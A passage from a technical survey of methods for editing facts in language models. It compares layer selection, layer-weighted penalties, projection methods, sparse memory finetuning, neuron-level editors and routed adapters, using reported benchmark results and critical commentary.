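| After training only the other layers | 72.0% | 60.3% |

In these figures, training every layer erased the most edits rather than the fewest. Training only the edited layers still erased more edits than training only the unedited ones, as Cheng and colleagues report. The differences are small at 1,000 edits. The main result still holds, since training only layers that held none of the edited weights destroyed between a quarter and two fifths of the edits.

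Edits to GPT-J were more resistant to later training. After 100 zsRE edits with MEMIT, training only the edited layers lowered the edits' success rate from 99.1% to 95.8%, and training only the other layers lowered it to 86.4%. The second drop may be larger because more layers were trained. In a set of 100 CounterFact edits, none were lost, whichever layers Cheng and colleagues trained.

The likely reason is that layers depend on one another's outputs. Cheng and colleagues also measured how much editing changed each layer's activations. The main changes began at the edited layers and continued through the later ones, whose weights were unchanged.

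If training the unedited layers can erase an edit, then editing a few layers can presumably also disturb older facts that depend on frozen ones. The effect may differ greatly in size, since fine-tuning on a large set of questions changes a model far more than one edit does. But freezing the layers that Lin and colleagues call shared can't guarantee that the knowledge in them remains usable. Freezing protects their weights, but changes from the edited layers can still pass through the running total.

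### Choosing layers for a confined edit

None of these experiments shows directly why AdaLoRA-L preserved more answers than AdaLoRA, so we can only infer what they imply for confining an edit. There is fairly good evidence that layers differ and that the best ones depend on the model, but much less that each target needs its own layers. One way to test this for AdaLoRA-L would be to choose eight layers of Qwen2.5-Coder once and use them for all 75 functions. If specificity stayed near 88, the separate scores for each function would be unnecessary.

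How a user picks those layers also matters. Datta and colleagues defined their golden layers by effectiveness, and on two models, edits to the layers their score selected were slightly less specific than edits to random layers. Anyone who wants to limit side effects should therefore compare layers on specificity, preferably with near neighbours of the target. The comparison should include only edits that work equally well, because otherwise it will favor layers where the edit is weak.

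The amount of change can't explain everything. Equal-sized groups of layers gave different results, and Xie and Alanwar found that equal-sized changes did more harm in weight matrices past the intruder threshold than in the others. Yet in Xiong and colleagues' results, most of the apparent effect of the number of layers disappeared when two edits generalized equally well. If the same is true of single facts, a gentler edit to all layers could match a restricted one on many models, and it might learn better. Even at rank 2, Ramnauth and Scassellati's all-layer adapters learned far more of the facts than any group of eight layers did.

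To test whether the choice of layers matters for a particular model, one could make the same 100 edits in each of four sets of layers, for example an early group, a late group, a random group of the same size and the whole model, at three learning rates. At about four seconds per edit, roughly what AdaLoRA-L took, the 1,200 edits would take about 80 minutes, plus the time for testing. For each set, one would keep the lowest learning rate at which the edits still worked on reworded prompts, then compare how many neighbouring answers had changed.

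## Ways to protect knowledge inside the edited layers

Freezing applies to a whole layer, so it doesn't protect unrelated knowledge in the layers that are still trained, and it may freeze a layer that the edit needs to change. Even with the shared layers frozen, AdaLoRA-L made Qwen2.5-Coder call a different function on about one in nine similar prompts. Such side effects are to be expected, because a single feed-forward matrix in Llama-3-8B has 58.7 million weights and the model uses it for every token, so no such matrix could store only one fact. *LOKI*, which picks new layers for every edit, lists choosing whole layers as one of its limitations.

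Other methods limit side effects without excluding whole layers from the edit. They penalize changes more in some layers than in others, keep the update out of certain directions, train only a few parameters, or apply the update only to inputs that resemble the target.

### Penalties that vary by layer

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, let every layer change but make changes to the lower layers more expensive. They train LoRA with the loss

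L = L₀ + η Σ c_l ‖ΔW_l‖²

where L₀ is the usual loss, ΔW_l is the update in layer l, c_l is that layer's penalty weight and η sets the overall strength. In principle, the weights come from a version of causal tracing, which gave the lower layers the highest scores for general knowledge. To save computing, the experiments replace these scores with a fixed curve. The weight is 1 in the bottom third of the model, falls through the middle third and stays at a minimum τ in the top third. Halfway through the middle third it is τ + (1 − τ)/8, or about 0.21 if τ is 0.1.

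Fine-tuning Llama-7B on 170,000 commonsense questions with plain LoRA lowered its average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 29.8% to 23.1%. With L2-LoRA, the score fell only to 28.3%. L2-LoRA also learned the new task better, scoring 65.6% on one of the task's test sets, compared with 61.3% for plain LoRA.

The MMLU result is weaker than it looks. Guessing among four options scores about 25%, so the original model scored less than five points above chance. LoRA's 23.1% also comes from an earlier paper. In a second experiment, which trained the model on three tasks in turn, LoRA scored 25.7% after training on the same commonsense data, which halves L2-LoRA's advantage. After all three tasks, LoRA scored 23.3% and L2-LoRA scored 23.6%, both no better than guessing.

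MMLU, on which the model started well above chance, gives better support for restraining the lower layers. Training only the two lowest layers on mathematics lowered the MMLU score from 43.95% to 40.37% and left the score on AddSub, a set of arithmetic problems, at 3.29%. Training only the two highest layers left MMLU at 43.85% and raised AddSub to 13.42%. Factual edits may behave differently, since Yang and colleagues found that edits to early layers carried over best to rewordings.

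The penalty adds no parts to the model and needs very little extra computing, but someone has to choose its strength and the shape of the curve. Zhang, Xie and Zhang don't report a run with an equal penalty in every layer, so some of the benefit could come from a gentler update overall.

### Keeping the update out of protected directions

A penalty on size treats all changes of the same size alike, even though a change affects an old answer only if the old input overlaps with it. Projection methods use this fact directly. AlphaEdit, the forerunner, starts from a matrix K₀ whose columns are keys that the model computes from ordinary text. It looks for directions n in which K₀K₀ᵀ has a singular value of zero. For such a direction,

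nᵀK₀K₀ᵀn = ‖K₀ᵀn‖² = 0

so n is perpendicular to every sampled key. AlphaEdit collects these directions as the columns of a matrix N, forms the projection P = NNᵀ, and restricts the edit to the form ΔP. For any sampled key k₀,

(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀ + ΔN(Nᵀk₀) = Wk₀

The output for that key stays exactly the same, however large Δ is.

Projecting an edit away from the sampled keys can increase its effect on old keys outside the sample, or make the edit impossible. Suppose keys have three entries and all the sampled ones have zero as their third entry, so the edit may use only the third direction. A new fact with key (3, 0, 4) can still be stored, but only through its third entry. The smallest update that moves its output by δ then has size ‖δ‖/4 instead of ‖δ‖/5. The output for an old key outside the sample, say (0, 0, 5), moves by 1.25δ, compared with 0.8δ under the unprotected update. If the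 new key were (5, 0, 0), the projection would remove all of it and no edit would be possible.

In practice the protection is only approximate. With enough text, the keys usually have some component in every direction, so no singular value is exactly zero. AlphaEdit therefore also uses directions whose singular values fall below a threshold, and edits along these directions slightly change the layer's output for old keys. *LOKI* estimates that collecting the keys for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct takes about 56 hours on an A100 graphics processor. AlphaEdit edits only five layers, which would take about five hours by the same estimates.

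*LOKI* avoids this step by taking the directions from the weight matrix itself. The second feed-forward matrix has more columns than rows, so some input directions always have no effect on its output. The method projects each training step onto 1,000 to 3,000 of these directions, depending on the task. The argument is that gradient descent builds a matrix out of terms of the form error times xᵀ, so if the starting weights were close to zero, a direction perpendicular to every training input would have no effect on the output.

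The protection requires that old inputs make little use of the directions a matrix ignores, but a matrix can ignore a direction that old inputs use heavily. For example, W = (1, 0) reads the first entry of an input and ignores the second, so the input (2, 3) gives 2. An update of (0, 1) lies entirely in the ignored direction, yet it changes the output to 5. *LOKI* acknowledges in its appendix that only some of the ignored directions are safe. In Llama-3 and Mistral-7B, the ignored directions were closer to AlphaEdit's protected ones than random directions were, so the method probably gives partial protection, without AlphaEdit's guarantee.

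Even so, it worked well in the experiments. The most useful experiment for comparing projection with layer selection applied 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one after another, with each component switched on or off.

| Projection | Layers chosen for each edit | Effectiveness | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| No | Yes | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
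| Yes | No | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Projection helped specificity far more than choosing layers did, but choosing layers helped generalization far more. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of choosing layers, because the runs without it trained AlphaEdit's five early layers, while the others trained three layers, mostly late ones. A fixed set of three late layers might have worked as well.

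Projection also matters much more for a long series of edits than for one. After a single edit to Llama-3, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer had a specificity of 0.95, against 0.99 for *LOKI* and 0.82 for AdaLoRA. After 1,000 edits, specificity was 0.11 for fine-tuning, 0.88 for *LOKI* and 0.26 for AdaLoRA. These scores come from zsRE's random facts, which miss most damage close to the target. On a dataset about newly prominent people and things, *LOKI* scored 0.81 after 75 edits to GPT-J, below AlphaEdit's 0.97. *LOKI* took 17.6 seconds per edit on a faster H200 processor, partly because it decomposes the selected matrices again for each edit.

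Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, apply projections to LoRA. They decompose the original matrix into pieces σuvᵀ and protect the strongest 16 or 128. With the protected u's as the columns of U and the protected v's as the columns of V, the update is

ΔW = (I − UUᵀ) BA (I − VVᵀ)

For a protected input direction v, VVᵀv equals v, so the right-hand bracket maps v to zero and ΔWv = 0. The left-hand bracket removes any change to the output along the protected u's. Together they leave each protected piece of the original matrix unchanged. Xiong and Xie compute the pieces approximately, but only 0.3% of the squared size of one measured update fell in the 128 protected output directions.

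However, the guarantee covers only the protected directions, and real inputs mix many directions. If an input is 0.8v + 0.6w, with v protected and w not, its output still shifts by 0.6ΔWw. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, protecting 128 directions leaves 3,968 unprotected. The projection also doesn't limit the update's strength, so training could still create an intruder dimension among the unprotected directions. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* gives another reason for caution by arguing that shifts do the most harm along weak directions, meaning those in which activations vary little. These needn't be the weak directions of a weight matrix, but the two could overlap.

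The benefit was modest. After training on mathematics, LLaMA-2 7B averaged 49.6% on three sets of commonsense and science questions with LoRA and 51.7% with 128 protected directions. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems of GSM8K also rose, from 44.9% to 49.4%. After training on commonsense questions, the gains on mathematics, code and reading comprehension were all below one point. Xiong and Xie give no scores for the original model, so it's unclear how much forgetting there was to prevent. Protecting the directions increased training time from 5 hours 13 minutes to 6 hours 12 minutes. Xiong and Xie tested training on whole tasks, not edits to single facts.

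### Training only a few parameters

Sparse memory finetuning, from Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, depends on a memory with a million slots, which replaces the feed-forward part of one of the model's 22 layers. Each slot has a key and a value. For every token, the layer runs four different queries in parallel, finds the 32 slots whose keys best match each query, and combines their values.

To teach the model a fact, the method scores each slot i by

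(c(i) / Σ c(j)) · log( (|B| + 1) / (b(i) + 1) )

where c(i) is how often the new text uses the slot, |B| is the number of background batches (1,000, drawn from web text) and b(i) is how many of those batches use the slot at all. A slot that accounts for 5% of the new text's lookups but appears in every background batch scores 0.05 × log 1 = 0. A slot that accounts for only 1% of lookups but appears in nine background batches scores 0.01 × log(1001/10), or about 0.046. The method trains the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

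AdaLoRA-L applies the same principle to whole layers. There is direct evidence that leaving out shared memory slots helps. When Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues trained the same number of slots but chose them by raw use, the model learned about as much but forgot more. The gap widened when they trained only 50 slots. This comparison holds constant both the number of trained parts and, roughly, the amount learned, which the comparison between AdaLoRA and AdaLoRA-L does not.

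The model learned slightly less and forgot considerably more when the background was the taught facts instead of web text. This suggests that AdaLoRA-L might also do better if it compared function calls with other kinds of text.

A single fact seems to need few slots. For the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, 169 slots were active in every training paraphrase and in the test question, and training 25 slots was enough for a correct answer.

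The sparse method's 11% loss on Natural Questions, against 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning, partly reflects a difference in optimizers. The sparse method used plain stochastic gradient descent, and the other two used AdamW. With plain gradient descent, the LoRA run that best learned the new facts lowered the Natural Questions score from about 0.14 to 0.09, a loss of roughly a third. But that run scored only 0.58 on the new facts, while the sparse method exceeded 0.7. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues report that the sparse method also forgot less when all three used AdamW.

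The main cost is that ordinary models have no memory layer. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added three to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They discarded the feed-forward parts of three layers, put untrained memories in their place and trained these on general conversations until the model recovered. They also tried scoring slots by

p(i) log( p(i) / p₀(i) )

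where p(i) is the slot's share of use in the new text and p₀(i) its share in the background. The results were mixed. The original score preserved Natural Questions better when the model learned from TriviaQA, and the new one was more stable on another dataset, SimpleQA. Goyal and colleagues show the results only as curves and compare the method with full fine-tuning but not with LoRA. They also don't say how much the original model lost when they replaced its layers, which is a serious gap for a method meant to preserve knowledge.

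An editor can make sparse updates to an ordinary model by changing only some of its neurons. A feed-forward neuron consists of a row of the first matrix and the matching column of the second. *Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces NMKE, an editor that amplifies each neuron's contribution and measures how much more likely the target answer becomes. NMKE then selects general neurons, which help on many prompts, and specific neurons, which help strongly on at least one. The edit follows AlphaEdit but changes only the selected neurons.

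After 2,000 sequential zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NMKE had an effectiveness of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.71, while AlphaEdit had fallen to 0.32 and 0.06. On CounterFact, NMKE's specificity was much lower, at 0.38, though AlphaEdit's was only 0.04. After just ten zsRE edits, AlphaEdit was slightly ahead on effectiveness, generalization and specificity, so NMKE's finer selection seems to help mainly with long series of edits. NMKE took 22 to 30 seconds per edit, depending on how it scored the neurons, and AlphaEdit took 22.

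NMKE edits general neurons, which conflicts with the idea of leaving shared parts alone. Switching off ten general neurons in LLaMA2-7B cut accuracy on college biology questions from 37.5% to 4.2%, so these neurons are essential. Yet editing only general neurons gave the best specificity of the four selection rules that Liu, Sun and colleagues compared, at about 0.80 against 0.70. A neuron can be essential to the model and still tolerate a small adjustment. The edits may also have been weaker, because narrower selections tended to score higher on specificity and lower on effectiveness. For example, restricting edits to neurons that were both general and specific raised specificity after 1,000 edits from 0.77 to 0.84 but lowered effectiveness from 0.95 to 0.72.

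### Adapters that switch on for matching inputs

A routed adapter applies an edit only when the input looks like the edit's target, so most inputs still use the original weights. SoLA, the method in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026), trains a separate rank-4 adapter for each edit and stores it with a key, the vector for the prompt's last token at the first edited layer. For each new input, SoLA finds the nearest stored key. If the distance is below 0.01, it adds that key's adapter in all the edited layers. Otherwise the model runs on its original weights.

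With routing, an edit does not shift an unrelated input outside the threshold, even if that input overlaps strongly with the target. Deleting a key also undoes its edit. When asked which constellation contains the star Nu Cancri, a small model answered "Hydra" before the edit, "Cancer" after it, and "Hydra" again once the key was deleted.

Luo and colleagues tested different layers by editing BERT, a 12-layer language model, to reclassify US Supreme Court documents.

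| Layers edited | Accuracy on edited documents | Accuracy on unedited documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| 3–5 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 6–8 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 9–11 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The choice of layers had almost no effect on unedited documents but a large effect on the edits. This makes sense if the router, rather than the adapter's location, determines which inputs change. In layers 3–5, edits scored 1.00 when they were made, but final accuracy was 0.68. SoLA never alters an adapter or key after training it, so the router probably chose the wrong adapter or none.

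Routing errors can damage both unrelated and edited answers. An unrelated input that falls within the threshold receives an edit meant for something else, while a rewording of an edited input that falls outside it gets the old answer. An earlier method, MELO, groups edits into clusters and moves the cluster centres as new edits arrive. Luo and colleagues found that the more often the centres moved, the more often MELO retrieved a different adapter from the one it had trained for that input. Accuracy fell on both edited and unedited documents. SoLA's fixed keys prevent this drift, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

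A narrow threshold makes specificity easy to achieve and generalization hard. GRACE's function-call edits barely applied beyond the original prompts, and *LOKI* reports the same pattern for GRACE on zsRE. After one edit to Llama-3, GRACE scored 1.00 on both effectiveness and specificity but 0.46 on generalization. After 1,000 edits to Mistral-7B, it scored 0.02 on generalization.

New contexts are a harder test than rewordings. After an edit about OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, the last token of a question about that person's birthplace may have a vector far from the stored key. The adapter would then stay off, and the model would reason from the old fact. Luo and colleagues don't test this, and show only that the vectors for five questions lie close to those for their rewordings in a small model.

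Routing can transfer relatively well. WISE, which sends matching inputs to an edited copy of a feed-forward part, had the best result on the dataset of newly prominent people and things. The editing methods learned from short descriptions written by GPT-4 and were tested on Wikipedia passages. After 75 edits, WISE scored 0.38 on those passages, *LOKI* 0.36, GRACE 0.22 and the unedited model 0.21. WISE also kept a specificity of 0.99. On zsRE, however, its effectiveness with Llama-3 fell from 0.99 after one edit to 0.54 after 1,000.

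SoLA's results on larger models are hard to interpret because Luo and colleagues report only perplexity. On unedited text from one dataset, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 144 with SoLA, 153 with MELO and 244 with GRACE. All three methods keep the original weights, so the figures should have been identical if none of the routers had reacted to this text. Some edits evidently affected the model's predictions on it, but without the original model's perplexity, we can't tell which methods caused this or whether the effect was harmful.

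Storage grows with every edit. A rank-4 adapter on one large feed-forward matrix of Llama-3-8B has 73,728 parameters, so 10,000 edits would need 737 million, about 9% of the model's size. The model also has to search the stored keys for each input, and merging the adapters into the original weights would remove the routing.

### Compared with selecting layers

Layer selection needs little preparation and adds nothing to the finished model. Several finer-grained methods have the same advantages, but their tests differ too much to rank the methods.

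| Method | Needed in advance | Parts added to the model | Largest test described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA-L | Gradients for the target and for other targets | None | 7 billion parameters, single edits |
| L2-LoRA | A penalty curve, or causal tracing scores | None | 7 billion, whole tasks |
| AlphaEdit | Keys from a large sample of text | None | 8 billion, 2,000 edits |
| LOKI | Only the model's weights | None | 8 billion, 1,000 edits |
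| OPLoRA | Only the model's weights | None | 7 billion, whole tasks |
| Sparse memory finetuning | Slot use on background text | A memory layer | 1.3 billion, 1,000 facts |
| NMKE | Presumably the same keys as AlphaEdit | None | 8 billion, 2,000 edits |
| SoLA | A distance threshold | An adapter and a key per edit | 8 billion, perplexity only |

The methods that need only the model's weights are the easiest to apply but use the least information about what to protect. AlphaEdit and sparse memory finetuning use ordinary text, so they can account for knowledge unrelated to the edit, while AdaLoRA-L uses only other targets. A developer with a sample of the code that a model must still handle could use it as the background for either kind of method.

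For a single correction, a well-chosen layer and a gentle update may be enough, since most of the advantage of projections and neuron selection appeared after hundreds of edits. For a long series of edits, combining methods looks more promising than using one alone. Adding the layer selection from *LOKI* to AlphaEdit made little difference up to 100 edits. After 1,000, it raised effectiveness from 0.76 to 0.94 and specificity from 0.65 to 0.78, though generalization fell from 0.88 to 0.80. A similar test for low-rank edits would apply OPLoRA's projections to the eight layers that AdaLoRA-L trains in Qwen2.5-Coder. This would require no extra data and would not slow the finished model.
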